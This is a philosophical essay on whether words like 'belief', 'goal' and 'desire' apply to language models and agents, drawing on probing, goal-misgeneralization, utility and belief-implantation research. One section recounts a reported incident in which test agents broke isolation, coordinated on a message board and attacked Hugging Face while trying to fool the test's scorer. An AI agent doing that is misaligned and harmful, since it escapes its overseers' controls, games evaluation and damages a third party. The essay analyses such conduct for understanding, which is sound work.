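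Suppose, though, that most users are sincere but mistaken when they say that a chatbot believes something. They think, for example, that it remembers them from last week and has been wondering how they are. If they keep talking this way, "belief" may come to refer to whatever chatbots have, just as "Madagascar" came to name the island because enough people mistakenly used it that way. Critics who had been right to deny that chatbots have beliefs would then become wrong, only because so many people had ignored them.

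Grzankowski and colleagues answer part of this worry. They treat common usage as evidence of what "belief" refers to now, but they allow science to overrule it, as it would for someone fooled by ELIZA. Repeating a mistake isn't enough to change what a word refers to. However often people mistake scarecrows for men in fog, "man" doesn't come to refer to scarecrows, because they correct themselves when they get closer.

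We could test chatbot users in a similar way, by explaining how the system works and asking whether they still think it has beliefs. If they say no, their earlier remarks were mistakes and don't support the view that "belief" refers to a wider kind. If they say yes, they may have meant the wider kind all along, or the word's meaning may be starting to change, as the meaning of "bird" did for Wilson's islanders when the aeroplane landed.

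Over a generation or two, "belief" could come to refer to states of machines as well as people. It is unlikely to lose its original reference, as "Madagascar" did when it stopped referring to part of the African mainland, because we will go on using it about one another every day. "Chatbots have beliefs" would be true in the new usage, but that would not show that it was true in the old one.

Grzankowski and colleagues also say that if critics discredited all attributions of mental states to models, we might have reason to replace the everyday concept with scientific ones. This seems too drastic. When biologists found that kelp wasn't a plant, they kept the word "plant" and stopped applying it to kelp. If chatbots turn out to have no beliefs, we can stop saying that they do and go on talking about what people believe.

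### An undemanding sense of "belief"

Many users also think that language models are conscious to some degree, and Freire and colleagues report that people are more inclined to think so the more they use them. Grzankowski and colleagues give this usage much less weight. They regard consciousness as a demanding state that may require emotional sensitivity, self-awareness and a highly integrated mind, whereas some plausible theories of belief and desire require much less. So they rely more on theories of each state than on what people say when deciding which attributions to accept.

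They claim that we may attribute beliefs to a model if it meets the conditions of a plausible undemanding theory of belief, provided we make clear that we are using "belief" in that undemanding way. They do not claim that any such theory is true. Their example is Jerry Fodor's theory. On this theory, to believe that the bridge is closed is to have an internal state that represents the bridge as closed and has the causes and effects that beliefs have in folk psychology.

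An obvious objection is that this makes the claim trivial. If "belief" means whatever meets Fodor's conditions, then anything that meets them has beliefs. Grzankowski and colleagues answer that the conditions are not an arbitrary list. Even if Fodor left out something that human beliefs involve, such as self-awareness or emotion, he may still have described a simpler but real kind of mental state, which they call F-belief.

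This answers the charge of triviality well, because experiments could show that a model has no F-beliefs. The route-planning model's stored representation probably isn't an F-belief, since it has none of a belief's usual effects on what the model does.

But the answer doesn't settle what "belief" refers to. A sceptic can agree that a model has F-beliefs and deny that it has beliefs, just as she can agree that sea lettuce belongs to Viridiplantae and deny that it is a plant. People who have agreed to use "belief" for F-belief don't need common usage as evidence of what they mean. Common usage would matter to the claim that "belief" already refers to F-belief and that whatever else human beliefs involve is inessential, but Grzankowski and colleagues stop short of claiming this.

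People usually feel uncomfortable when evidence goes against what they believe, and on one psychological theory this discomfort is part of what a belief is. A machine that never felt uncomfortable might then have no beliefs, whereas on a much looser theory even a chess computer has them. Observing more people cannot settle which theory is right if nearly all of them feel the discomfort.

### Measuring confidence

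Experimenters cannot wait for philosophers to agree about this. Keeling and Street describe three main ways in which they measure how confident a model is:

- They ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage.
- They ask the same question many times and count the answers. If 40 out of 100 answers name David Fincher as the director of *Fight Club*, 35 name Sofia Coppola and 25 name Quentin Tarantino, the model's confidence in Fincher is supposedly about 40 per cent.
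- They ask whether a statement is true or false, and record the probability that the model gives to the token "true".

The percentage that a model states depends partly on chance, because the software that runs the model picks each token at random, with some tokens more likely than others. Counting many answers reduces the effect of chance, but the counts still depend on a setting called temperature. The model gives each possible token a score, x, and at temperature T the token's probability is e^(x/T) divided by the sum of the same expression for all possible tokens.

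Suppose a model can answer only "open" or "closed", and that "open" is three times as likely at a temperature of 1.

| Temperature | Odds of "open" to "closed" | Expected answers of "open" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| 1 | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| 2 | 1.7 to 1 | 63% |

The model is the same in every row, so a difference in what it believes cannot explain why the rows differ. Software can also exclude less likely tokens from the lottery. If it excluded "closed", every answer would be "open", and the model would appear certain.

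Keeling and Street suggest sampling at the temperature used in training, usually 1, without excluding any tokens. Even then, they say, nobody has explained why the counts should match the model's credences, if it has any. Reading the token probabilities directly avoids sampling, but those are probabilities of words, and a credence is confidence in a claim. For example, a model might divide its probability between "open" and "passable", although either word would mean to the driver that she can cross.

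### Four standards for probes

A probe bypasses the model's answers, but information about what is true need not be a belief. Keeling and Street point out that a probe could also detect truth from a model's desires, if the strength of those desires happened to be correlated with the truth. Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein therefore proposed four standards in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024). An internal state can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree:

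- Accuracy: the state is usually correct about matters on which we would expect the model to have true beliefs.
- Coherence: the state respects logical relations between claims. If it strongly represents the bridge as closed, for instance, it should not also strongly represent it as open.
- Uniformity: the model represents truth in the same way across different subjects, such as roads, chemistry and history.
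- Use: the model draws on the state when it produces its output.

A probe can meet one standard and fail another. In earlier work, Levinstein and Herrmann found that probes that seemed to distinguish true sentences from false ones did not generalize reliably to sentences containing "not". Such a probe may have detected some other feature that the true sentences in its training set happened to share.

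The Othello network does well on accuracy and use, but its representations concern a single game, so they provide little evidence about uniformity. Victor's probe seems accurate about the bridge, but he trained it only on sentences about open and closed roads, so he doesn't yet know whether it would work for anything else. The probe does worst on use, since the model keeps sending drivers across the bridge.

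The standards come from a representational theory of belief like Victor's, but the fourth also covers part of what Anna cares about. Victor could drop that standard and say that a belief can exist without affecting anything. He would then have to explain why the state is the model's belief and not just information an outsider can extract.

### Implanting facts

Another way to study belief is to try to give a model a new one. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), Stewart Slocum and colleagues compared several ways to do this. They stated a claim in the model's input, edited particular parts of the network, or trained the model further on documents, written by a language model, that treated the claim as true.

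They then tested how deeply each method had implanted the claim. They checked whether the model applied the claim to related problems, such as rough estimates that depended on it only after several steps of reasoning, and whether it kept to the claim when they challenged the model or had it examine its own answers. Finally, they used probes to see whether the model represented the claim the same way as things it had learned in ordinary training.

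Neither stating the claim nor editing the network implanted it deeply. Training on documents often did, and the model then treated the claim much like ordinary knowledge. But claims that contradicted basic facts about the world were fragile, and the probes could distinguish them from ordinary knowledge.

A model that repeats a claim when asked, but doesn't reason from it or stick to it when challenged, would pass a simple test of belief and fail a stricter one. The failure matters on Anna's theory because the model has only a few of the dispositions that go with the belief, and on Victor's because the model may not have stored the claim in the right way. Anna and Victor could use the same experiment and still disagree about which of its tests measured belief itself and which measured only its usual signs.

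### One thing or two?

Two measures of a model's beliefs may disagree because one is faulty or because they measure different things. A probe that fails on sentences containing "not" is probably faulty, and a better one might agree with the model's answers. Sampling a model at different temperatures gives different counts of each answer, but we understand why, so the difference is no evidence that the model has several kinds of confidence.

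The study of implanted claims gives some evidence that behaviour and internal representation are signs of the same thing. The probes also found something unusual about the claims that were fragile under challenge. But training on documents could have affected the model's reasoning and its representations separately. To find out, researchers would have to alter only the representation, as Li and colleagues did with the Othello board, and see whether the model's estimates and its answers under challenge also changed.

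Anna and Victor could try this with the route-planning model. Suppose engineers strengthen the activity that the probe classifies as "closed", and the model starts sending drivers another way. That would mean the representation can affect the routes but was too weak to do so before. Anna and Victor would then be disagreeing about how much influence the same state needs to count as a belief.

Suppose instead that the routes stay the same however much the engineers strengthen the activity, and that something else in the model determines them. The probe and Anna's tests would then be measuring different things. The probe would still show what information the model had taken in, and the tests would still help predict where it would send drivers. Neither measurement would show that the other was wrong. Anna and Victor would know that the model contained two things where they had expected one,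 but if "belief" partially denotes both, no further experiment on the model could show which one is the belief.

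## "Goal" and "desire" applied to AI systems

When researchers say that a language model believes something, they borrow a word from everyday talk about people. But engineers gave "goal" their own definition for machines more than eighty years ago, and they have added others since.

### Torpedoes, clocks and glasses of water

During the Second World War, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow worked on a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. In *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Pickering says this work led to a short essay they wrote with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth. The essay, *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943), called behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". A goal, in their sense, was a final condition in which the behaving thing stands in a definite relation, in space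 or time, to some other thing.

A torpedo that steers towards a ship behaves purposefully in this sense. A clock doesn't, although somebody designed it for a purpose, because its hands don't move towards a final position. Rosenblueth and colleagues admitted that "may be interpreted" was vague. They were more precise about a narrower class, behaviour controlled by negative feedback. The torpedo belongs to this class because it uses signals from the ship to correct its course according to how far off target it is.

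Yet Rosenblueth and colleagues based the concept of purpose on human action. A person who lifts a glass of water chooses to bring it to her mouth, but not which muscles to contract. They thought the purpose of such an act was a physiological fact that did not depend on an observer's interpretation. Their essay therefore fixes the reference of "purpose" in two ways. Human acts serve as samples, much as in the causal theory of reference, and feedback supplies a definition. They saw signs that purposeful human acts also depend on feedback. Some patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps to control movement, swing the glass more and more widely as it nears the mouth, until the water spills. A machine that overcorrects misses a moving target in the same way.

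But the definition can fail to fit the samples. A man who reaches into the fridge for milk has a purpose even if his daughter finished the milk last night. No signals come from the milk, and he can't end up in any relation to it. Milk is his goal because of something in him, and Rosenblueth and colleagues deliberately left a thing's inner organisation out of their account.

### Four uses of the word

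AI researchers now use "goal" for at least four things:

- A training objective is what training pushes a system to achieve, such as a high reward.
- A fitted utility function assigns numbers to outcomes in such a way that the system mostly chooses the outcomes with higher numbers.
- An internal target is a state inside the system that represents an outcome and guides the system's actions towards it.
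- A purpose is what a person is trying to bring about and could give as her reason for acting. Designers and users have purposes for a machine, and one can also ask whether the machine has any of its own.

A training objective need not produce a matching internal target. Evolution favours mice that leave many descendants, but nobody expects a mouse to think about descendants. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) make this comparison for language models in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. One could say that a model's goal is to reduce its training loss, the measure of error that training lowers, but they wouldn't expect this goal to be psychological.

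### The agent that ran past the coin

In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on levels in which the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. Reaching the coin ended the level and earned a reward of 10, the only reward in the game. When they tested the agent on levels with the coin somewhere else, it tended to miss the coin and run on to the end of the level.

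| Use of "goal" | What the agent's goal was |
|---|---|
| Training objective | getting the coin |
| Utility function fitted to the training levels | getting the coin or reaching the end, equally well |
| Utility function fitted to the test levels | reaching the end |
| Internal target | unknown from its behaviour alone |
| Purpose of someone who trains it to collect coins | getting the coin |

Unlike the person in the last row, Langosco and colleagues wanted to see whether the agent would learn something other than what the reward was for.

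The internal target is unknown because this behavior could come from an agent that represents the end of the level and plans its way there, or from one that has a habit of moving right and represents no destination. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a repeat of the experiment and describes the agent as having the goal of reaching the end, which is a fair description of where it went. When the researchers let the coin appear anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the training levels, the agent learned to collect coins wherever they were.

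The original agent may not have ignored the coin. Langosco and colleagues worked out how often an agent that ignored the coin would miss it, and their agent missed it less often. In a later study, *CoinRun* (2023), a similar agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, against 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. This small advantage might come from a weak attraction to coins, or just from having learned to avoid monsters and lava. *CoinRun* favours the second explanation, because the agent kept moving right after passing the coin.

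One could test whether an agent represents a destination by building levels in which the route to the end first leads left. An agent with only a habit of moving right would get stuck against a wall. An agent that found its way around would be harder to explain without an internal target. Getting stuck would not rule out a target, though, since an agent could have one but plan too poorly to use it.

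### A score for goal-directedness

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we may attribute mental states such as goals to a system when this helps us predict its behavior. Their measure compares predictions made by assuming the system has a certain goal with predictions made by assuming it acts at random.

They illustrate it with a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. Suppose it goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time.

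1. Give the outcome "cheese" a utility of 1 and "no cheese" a utility of −1.
2. Predict that the mouse will go towards the cheese with probability e^β/(e^β + e^−β). The number β stands for how reliably the mouse pursues cheese, and at β = 0 the mouse moves at random.
3. Find the β that predicts the mouse best. Here it is log 2, which gives 2/(2 + 0.5), or 0.8.
4. Average the logarithms of the probabilities that this prediction gave to what the mouse did: 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50.
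5. Subtract the same average for a random guess, which is log 0.5, or −0.69. The score is 0.19.

A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, and one that moved at random would score 0. A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, because a negative β predicts its moves perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give this mouse a negative score instead.

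An invented version of the coin game illustrates the limits of what the measure can distinguish. Each level ends in a fork with an exit down one branch, and the agent always takes that branch.

| Position of the coin | Score for the coin | Score for the exit |
|---|---|---|
| Always on the exit's branch | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| On either branch, at random | 0 | 0.69 |

The first set of levels gives no reason to prefer one goal to the other. In the second set, the agent gets the coin half the time, no better than chance. Its inner workings are the same in both rows, so its coin score describes the agent only in relation to the levels it plays.

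The score also depends on which outcomes researchers think of measuring. If nobody had thought of the exit, the agent in the second row would have seemed to have no goal. If researchers instead measured goal-directedness towards an agent's own moves, any agent that always made the same move in the same situation could get the top score, because some utility function ranks exactly those moves highest. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think there would be little point in scoring a language model on the text it writes.

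They advise treating the score as evidence of goal-directedness, and one of their experiments shows why. They enlarged the target area in a small grid game from one square to as many as four. Agents that played perfectly then received lower goal-directedness scores for the reward they were maximising, because success was easier to achieve by luck. Similarly, a woman can aim to stay dry as much on a sunny day as in a storm, but staying dry in the sun is weaker evidence of that goal.

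Their measure also blurs the distinction between ends and means. If a system can affect an outcome only through some earlier state, it scores at least as high for the earlier state as for the outcome. By this measure, a commuter who can reach her office only by crossing a bridge is at least as goal-directed towards crossing the bridge as towards getting to work, though she would say that only getting to work was her purpose.

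### Preferences that don't improve the work

Researchers can also fit utilities to a model's stated choices. If a model chooses A over B, B over C and A over C, three numbers in descending order can describe its choices, but no such numbers exist if it chooses C over A instead. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) collected such choices from 18 open-source and 5 proprietary language models and found that fitted utilities described the larger models' choices better. They concluded that models acquire value systems that guide their actions.

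Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested the part about actions in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They first fitted utilities to seven models' choices between outcomes such as saving 60 giant pandas or adopting some tax policy. The utilities correctly predicted an average of 94.4 per cent of the choices held back from the fitting. Next they had each model write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and translate from Chinese. They told the model that each task was a competition and that, if its entry won, a sponsor would pay for a certain outcome. Three other language models compared entries in pairs without being told what was at stake.

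| First entry in the pair | Second entry in the pair | How often the first won |
|---|---|---|
| an outcome the model ranked high | an outcome it ranked low | 51.2% |
| an appeal to do especially well | no appeal | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class essayist" | "You are a skilled essayist" | 61.2% |
| a harmful outcome | no outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance. Larger differences in utility didn't help, and neither did letting the models reason before writing their essays. The other rows show that the models could write better or worse and that the judges could tell. The utilities fit the models' choices very well, but Zhou and Ackerman found no sign that the utilities describe something that makes a model try harder. They conclude that such utilities aren't the kind of desire that motivates an animal.

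That conclusion may be too strong, because trying harder is only one possible effect of a desire. A professional translator may much prefer that the prize money go to a hospital rather than a golf club, and still translate equally well for either. Zhou and Ackerman cite a study by Katarina Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched their advice about donations and their refusals, but had mixed or null effects on how well they performed tasks. Zhou and Ackerman also didn't test the latest frontier models, because of the cost.

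Another explanation is that a model might prefer that the pandas live but not believe the sponsor's promise. The last row of the table is some evidence against this, since the models wrote worse when the promised outcome was harmful. But Zhou and Ackerman chose harms that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, so the worse writing may have been a trained reaction to harmful words, which would not require any belief about the sponsor.

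### When beliefs and goals are both unknown

We can often predict what someone will do from what they believe and want, and knowing any two of the three gives us some idea of the third. With animals, we usually have a good idea of what they want. For example, if a dog takes unattended food only when its owner is out of the room, we can reasonably infer something about what it thinks the owner can see. Smith and colleagues point out that we often know neither the beliefs nor the goals of language models, so we have to infer both from their actions.

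The route-planning model shows how little they may settle. Suppose it compares the minutes a driver would save if the bridge were open with the minutes she would waste if it were closed. It multiplies each figure by the model's credence that the bridge is in that state, and it may give wasted minutes less weight than saved ones. Suppose also that engineers vary the figures and find that the model switches routes when the driver could either save five minutes or waste twenty.

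| Credence that the bridge is open | Weight of a wasted minute | Value of the minutes saved | Cost of the minutes wasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 × 5 = 4 | 0.2 × 20 × 1 = 4 |
| 0.5 | 1/4 | 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 | 0.5 × 20 × 1/4 = 2.5 |
| 0.2 | 1/16 | 0.2 × 5 = 1 | 0.8 × 20 × 1/16 = 1 |

Models that fitted these three rows would all choose the same route for every combination of minutes saved and wasted. The first model is fairly confident that the bridge is open and cares about the driver's time. The third is fairly confident that the bridge is closed and hardly minds if she has a wasted journey. Anna assumed that the model was trying to save drivers time when she took its routes as evidence that it didn't believe the bridge was closed.

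Engineers could try to hold the belief constant by telling the model that a certain drawbridge is open exactly half the time, then work out the weight from its choices. This works only if the model believes them. Smith and colleagues warn that a model's beliefs change easily with what it reads, and that models readily treat a description of a situation as a cue to role-play. The model might then play a character who believes the claim about the drawbridge, in which case the engineers would learn little about the ordinary route planner.

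Someone who lies that a bridge is open reveals what he believes when he takes another road. A model that only converses has no actions apart from its words, so if it gives two contradictory answers, an observer has to guess which one it believes. An AI agent that also drives a delivery van gives better evidence, because an observer can compare its route with its answers.

Smith and colleagues also apply Dennett's idea to beliefs. They allow that several attributions may predict equally well, and that there may then be no truth about which is right. On this view, the three rows could be three descriptions of one model. Victor would treat them as rival claims about what is stored inside the model, and would want to use probes to choose between them.

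### What seemed to motivate the Hugging Face agents

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on a hacking test called ExploitGym. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them communicated through an improvised message board, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the attack seemed "primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer" (the program that marked the test) rather than by stealing answer keys.

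METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts that included their written reasoning as well as their actions. These sources help with the problem of two unknowns because the agents wrote about both what they wanted and what they took to be true. They had already worked out the strings of characters that the test accepted as proof of success, but they thought the scorer would also check how they had obtained them, so they were looking for ways to fool it. OpenAI had set up no such check. An agent that wanted only to pass, and knew this, could have submitted its string and stopped. The false belief explains why the agents went to so much trouble, and why stolen answers would not have seemed enough to them.

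What the agents wrote is still only evidence of what motivated them. The best test would be to tell some agents that the scorer made no such check and see whether they joined the attack anyway. METR couldn't run this test on the model behind most of the agents, because OpenAI had withdrawn it from use. METR also relied heavily on other AI agents to read the transcripts. These readers made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading.

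METR's statement makes most sense as a cautious claim about the agents' internal targets, and it doesn't require them to have feelings. If "motivated" only summed up what the agents tended to choose, a fitted utility function that ranked information about the scorer above answer keys would be enough to make the statement true. But METR also cites the agents' reasoning, which bears on the motive only if representing the scorer's workings as something to find out helped to cause the attack. The statement isn't about a training objective, since METR didn't investigate how the behaviour arose in training. Nor is it about OpenAI's purpose, because the instructions were to use one specified weakness in each target.

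It also attributes the motive to the attack as a whole, though the agents involved had different motives. One that coordinated much of the earlier work hoped that Hugging Face's computers might be running the programs it had to break into, and seemed to lose interest when others found no sign of this. Many joined partly out of what METR calls a general inclination to help their peers. The attack could still have had that motive, just as a company can have a sales target that its receptionist doesn't care about.

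### Does desire require feeling?

It sounds natural to say that a torpedo's goal is to hit the ship, but odd to say that it desires to. Part of the difference is that "desire" has a narrower meaning in everyday use than in philosophy. In the philosophical sense, someone desires anything she is motivated to do, including filling in her tax return. In the everyday sense, she may have no desire to fill it in, even though her goal is to finish it by Friday.

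People also desire things they can do nothing about. A farmer in a drought may long for rain, but rain isn't one of his goals. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system always scores zero for an outcome it can't affect. That seems right for goals, but it means their score could not measure desire.

Since the farmer can't act on his desire for rain, we recognise it largely by his hope when clouds gather and his disappointment when they pass. We therefore rely on feelings more to identify desires than to identify goals. This doesn't show that feeling is part of what a desire is. In people, desires usually involve being moved to act, feeling pleased or frustrated, and learning from what is rewarding. As with belief, the human samples don't show which of these "desire" refers to.

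If "desire" names the motivating state, the delivery agent might desire to deliver its parcels. If it names something that includes feeling, the agent has desires only if it feels something. If desiring a thing means that the thing acts as a reward in learning, then the coin agent desired the coin throughout training, even while it was learning to run for the wall, and stopped desiring it when training ended. That is hard to accept. When food rewards a hungry person, something happens in her, whereas the coin's reward of 10 was a number in the training program.

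Zhou and Ackerman suggest that if models' preferences don't motivate them, models may also lack the feelings that go with such preferences in people. This inference is weak, because the farmer feels a great deal about rain and does nothing to bring it about. Inferring feelings from motivation is no better. The models wrote better when the researchers urged them to, but the torpedo also responds to signals, and few people suppose that it feels anything.

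### One word or several?

An engineer might say that the coin agent's goal was the coin, because the agent was rewarded for reaching it. A tester might say that its goal was the end of the level, because it ran there. Once each explains what she means, neither has to retract anything. To this extent "goal" is several terms with the same spelling, and the engineer's is a technical one, like "work" in physics. The uses are still related, since each connects something with an outcome. Similarly, "healthy" has different but related senses in "a healthy child" and "a healthy breakfast", and people don't argue about which of the two is really healthy.

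The tester could have a real disagreement with a colleague who studies the inside of the network. Suppose he finds that nothing in it represents the end of a level and that the agent moves right whenever it can. If the tester says, "So it wasn't trying to get to the end after all," she meant an internal target and had taken the agent's behaviour as evidence of one. If she insists that the end was its goal anyway, because assuming so still predicts what it does, she meant something closer to a fitted utility function. Before the discovery she may have had no reason to choose between the two, and in that case her use of "goal" partially denoted both.

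People could disagree about purpose in much the same way as Anna and Victor disagree about belief. If the colleague had found an internal target, someone could still ask whether the agent had a purpose of its own in the way that the man at the fridge does. She might require that the agent be able to give the target as a reason, or to abandon it when it conflicted with something more important. Her opponent might think that these abilities belong only to human purposes and aren't essential to having a purpose. The engineer who said "the coin" has no part in this argument, and nothing found in the network could show that she was wrong.

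## Choosing what the words shall mean

Some philosophers think that whether a machine has beliefs depends partly on how we choose to use the word "belief". People who disagree about the question usually assume instead that there is an answer to find.

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, asked whether machines can think, but refused to answer by examining how people normally use "machine" and "think". That, he said, would be like holding an opinion poll, which he thought absurd. He replaced the question with a game. An interrogator puts typed questions to a man and a woman in another room and tries to tell which is which. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong just as often if a machine took the man's place.

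Turing called the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss. Yet he also predicted that by the end of the twentieth century, usage and educated opinion would have changed so much that people could speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. His prediction covers two changes. People might learn something about machines that persuades them, or they might start using "think" more widely. If a poll found everyone saying "machines think", we could not tell from it which had happened.

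In *Robots*, Putnam (1964) imagined robots whose inner states relate to one another and to behaviour just as ours do. He argued that we have to decide, rather than discover, whether such robots are conscious. He preferred to call them conscious, since refusing to do so because their bodies are hard rather than soft seemed to him as silly as discriminating by skin colour.

Within ten years, Putnam was arguing that "water" refers to whatever our samples turn out to be, which nobody gets to decide. The two views are consistent if mental words work differently from "water". Our samples of water share one underlying structure, but human beliefs belong to several kinds at once. If research can't establish which kind "belief" refers to, we may have to decide. This applies less well to Putnam's own example of robot consciousness, because if a robot feels nothing when someone drops it, deciding to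 call it conscious won't change that.

Deciding what words mean may also change very little. The National Humanities Center's *Challenges for a Humanoid Robot* (2011) discusses C3PO, the robot from *Star Wars*, whose reports reliably match what it detects. Some philosophers would hesitate to say that a robot without sensations could mean what it said. Anyone can define "means what it says" to require feelings, but ignoring C3PO's warnings would be just as harmful under that definition.

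### How robots might come to "believe"

Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, compares beliefs to personality traits. An extravert's brain makes her outgoing, but being an extravert consists in being disposed to act, feel and think in certain ways, whatever the brain is like. He thinks believing something also consists in having such dispositions, including dispositions to act, to draw conclusions and to have experiences such as surprise.

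Schwitzgebel supports this with the example of two friends, Trina and Jordan, who both detest plaid dungarees. They have the same dispositions but work very differently inside. Suppose we said that Trina believes the dungarees are hideous and Jordan only "schmelieves" it. We would still want a word for what they share, because knowing it helps us avoid buying either of them dungarees for a birthday. We would also use that word for new acquaintances, whose inner workings we don't know. He concludes that what Trina and Jordan share is what we meant, or should have meant, by "believe" all along.

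Saying that a word should have had a wider meaning is very different from saying that it did. Travellers between Earth and Twin Earth might find it useful to have one word for both H₂O and XYZ, but that would not show that "water" had always referred to both. The story of Trina and Jordan is a good reason to adopt the wider word, but a weaker reason to think that we already have it.

*Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* describes Ben, who reads an email saying that the bridge he takes to work will be closed for a month. He realises at once that he will need another route, but he drives to the closed bridge on each of the next two days. Philosophers writing about similar cases have credited people like Ben with the belief they profess, with the opposite belief, with each in turn, or with both at once. In cases like this, Schwitzgebel thinks it is not quite right either to say that Ben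 believes the bridge is closed or to deny it, and that we should describe his dispositions in more detail. A simple answer may still be enough for a particular purpose, such as "yes" if we only want to know what Ben would tell a colleague, or "no" if we are deciding whether to ride to work with him.

The route-planning model is quite different from Ben, who says the bridge is closed when someone asks and slaps his forehead when he gets there. The model's stored representation affects neither its answers nor its routes. For Schwitzgebel, such a representation contributes nothing to belief by itself, so he would agree with Anna that the model does not believe the bridge is closed.

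Unlike Anna, he also thinks that a full believer needs conscious experience. He doesn't expect people to agree soon on whether machines have it, but they will still want to say what a robot is likely to do. He therefore suggests "belief*", which requires the right dispositions to act and infer but no experience. A language model believes* that Paris is the capital of France if it consistently says so when asked, relies on it in other answers, draws obvious conclusions from it, rarely denies it or claims not to know, and keeps to it until it gets evidence against it.

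When Schwitzgebel tried some models in March 2025, they did well on Paris but badly on less familiar topics. He asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It answered iron, then counted through the atomic numbers and changed its answer to cobalt. He concluded that it probably had no belief* about which element it was.

He thinks such talk will be hard to avoid with robots that share our spaces. Suppose a nursing robot leaves pills in a drawer, and someone moves them overnight. In the morning the robot rolls to the old drawer. We would naturally say that it thinks the pills are still there. People will drop the asterisk because it is hard to pronounce, and eventually "belief" may cover robots, much as "bird" came to cover aeroplanes for Wilson's islanders. Those who care about experience will then need a different word for what robots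 may lack.

### Quasi-belief

David Chalmers introduces the term "quasi-belief" and leaves the meaning of "belief" unchanged. A system has a quasi-belief that p if its behaviour can be interpreted, under an appropriate scheme of interpretation, as that of something that believes p. He defines quasi-desire in the same way. Interpretivist philosophers hold that this is what belief is. Chalmers only stipulates that it is what "quasi-belief" means, so in defining the term he makes no claim about belief that could be mistaken.

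By definition, a quasi-belief can also be a real belief. A driver who takes another road because she believes the bridge is closed also quasi-believes it, since her behaviour can be interpreted that way. In the abstract of a Simons Foundation seminar, *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers describes the models we talk to as quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A version for a May 2026 lecture, on the events site Bay Area Science, calls them "at least quasi-agents", which leaves room for them to be more. Someone who says that a model has *only* quasi-beliefs is making a further claim and needs an argument for it.

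Researchers can use "quasi-belief" and "quasi-desire" to explain and predict a system's behaviour without arguing about whether it has a mind. If a delivery agent quasi-desires to deliver its parcels and quasi-believes that the bridge on its route is closed, then, other things being equal, it will take another road. Someone who is sure that no machine believes anything can still accept this prediction and test it.

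However, quasi-belief treats Anna's and Victor's evidence differently. The route-planning model answers that the bridge is open and sends drivers across, so on the natural interpretation it quasi-believes that the bridge is open. Victor's probe found an internal state, which isn't behaviour and so doesn't give the model a quasi-belief that the bridge is closed. A proposal in Chalmers's *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) would suit Victor better. Chalmers suggests that researchers who study a system's internal states look for "generalized propositional attitudes", which need not belong to a mind. A thermostat, for example, may represent the temperature as 60 degrees and have the goal of reaching 70.

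The phrase "appropriate scheme of interpretation" is also underspecified. Several combinations of belief and desire can fit the same routes, and the definition of quasi-belief doesn't determine which one to attribute. Researchers would have to find behaviour that distinguishes them, or add something to the scheme.

### Is quasi-belief too cheap?

One objection is that even ELIZA might have quasi-desires. It kept asking its users about themselves, so one could interpret it as wanting to know more about them. If it does have quasi-desires, the term doesn't capture what seems so different about talking to a modern language model.

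Chalmers accepts that simple systems can have quasi-beliefs. He says a robot vacuum cleaner with a map can be interpreted as believing that a flat has a certain layout and desiring to cover the floor. The word's breadth is no more a fault than that of "moves", which applies to both snails and trains. Systems still differ in how many quasi-beliefs they have and how these work together. ELIZA, for example, would have answered a request for a way across the river with a question, so it had hardly any quasi-beliefs about bridges.

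Attributing states too easily is a much bigger problem for interpretivism itself. DeVita argues in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?* that interpretivism attributes mental states to too many artificial systems. Chalmers avoids this objection because having a quasi-belief doesn't imply having a mental state.

Others object that models are too unstable to have quasi-beliefs. If a user tells a model to play a villain, its quasi-beliefs may seem to reverse at once. Chalmers replies that a core of consistency is enough for interpretation, even if a model is too inconsistent on some subjects to have quasi-beliefs about them. This is reasonable, but it means that anyone who reports a quasi-belief should say in which circumstances they found it.

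A more serious objection is that the new word only postpones the question of whether a model really believes anything. An engineer who wants to predict detours can leave that question open. But Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue from an AI system's beliefs and desires to the conclusion that things can go well or badly for it. If we replace "desire" with "quasi-desire", the same reasoning would suggest that things go badly for a vacuum cleaner when someone shuts the kitchen door. The argument works only if the system has real desires or if there is a reason why some quasi-desires matter and others don't. Chalmers himself treats finding out whether AI systems have genuine mental states as a separate and important project.

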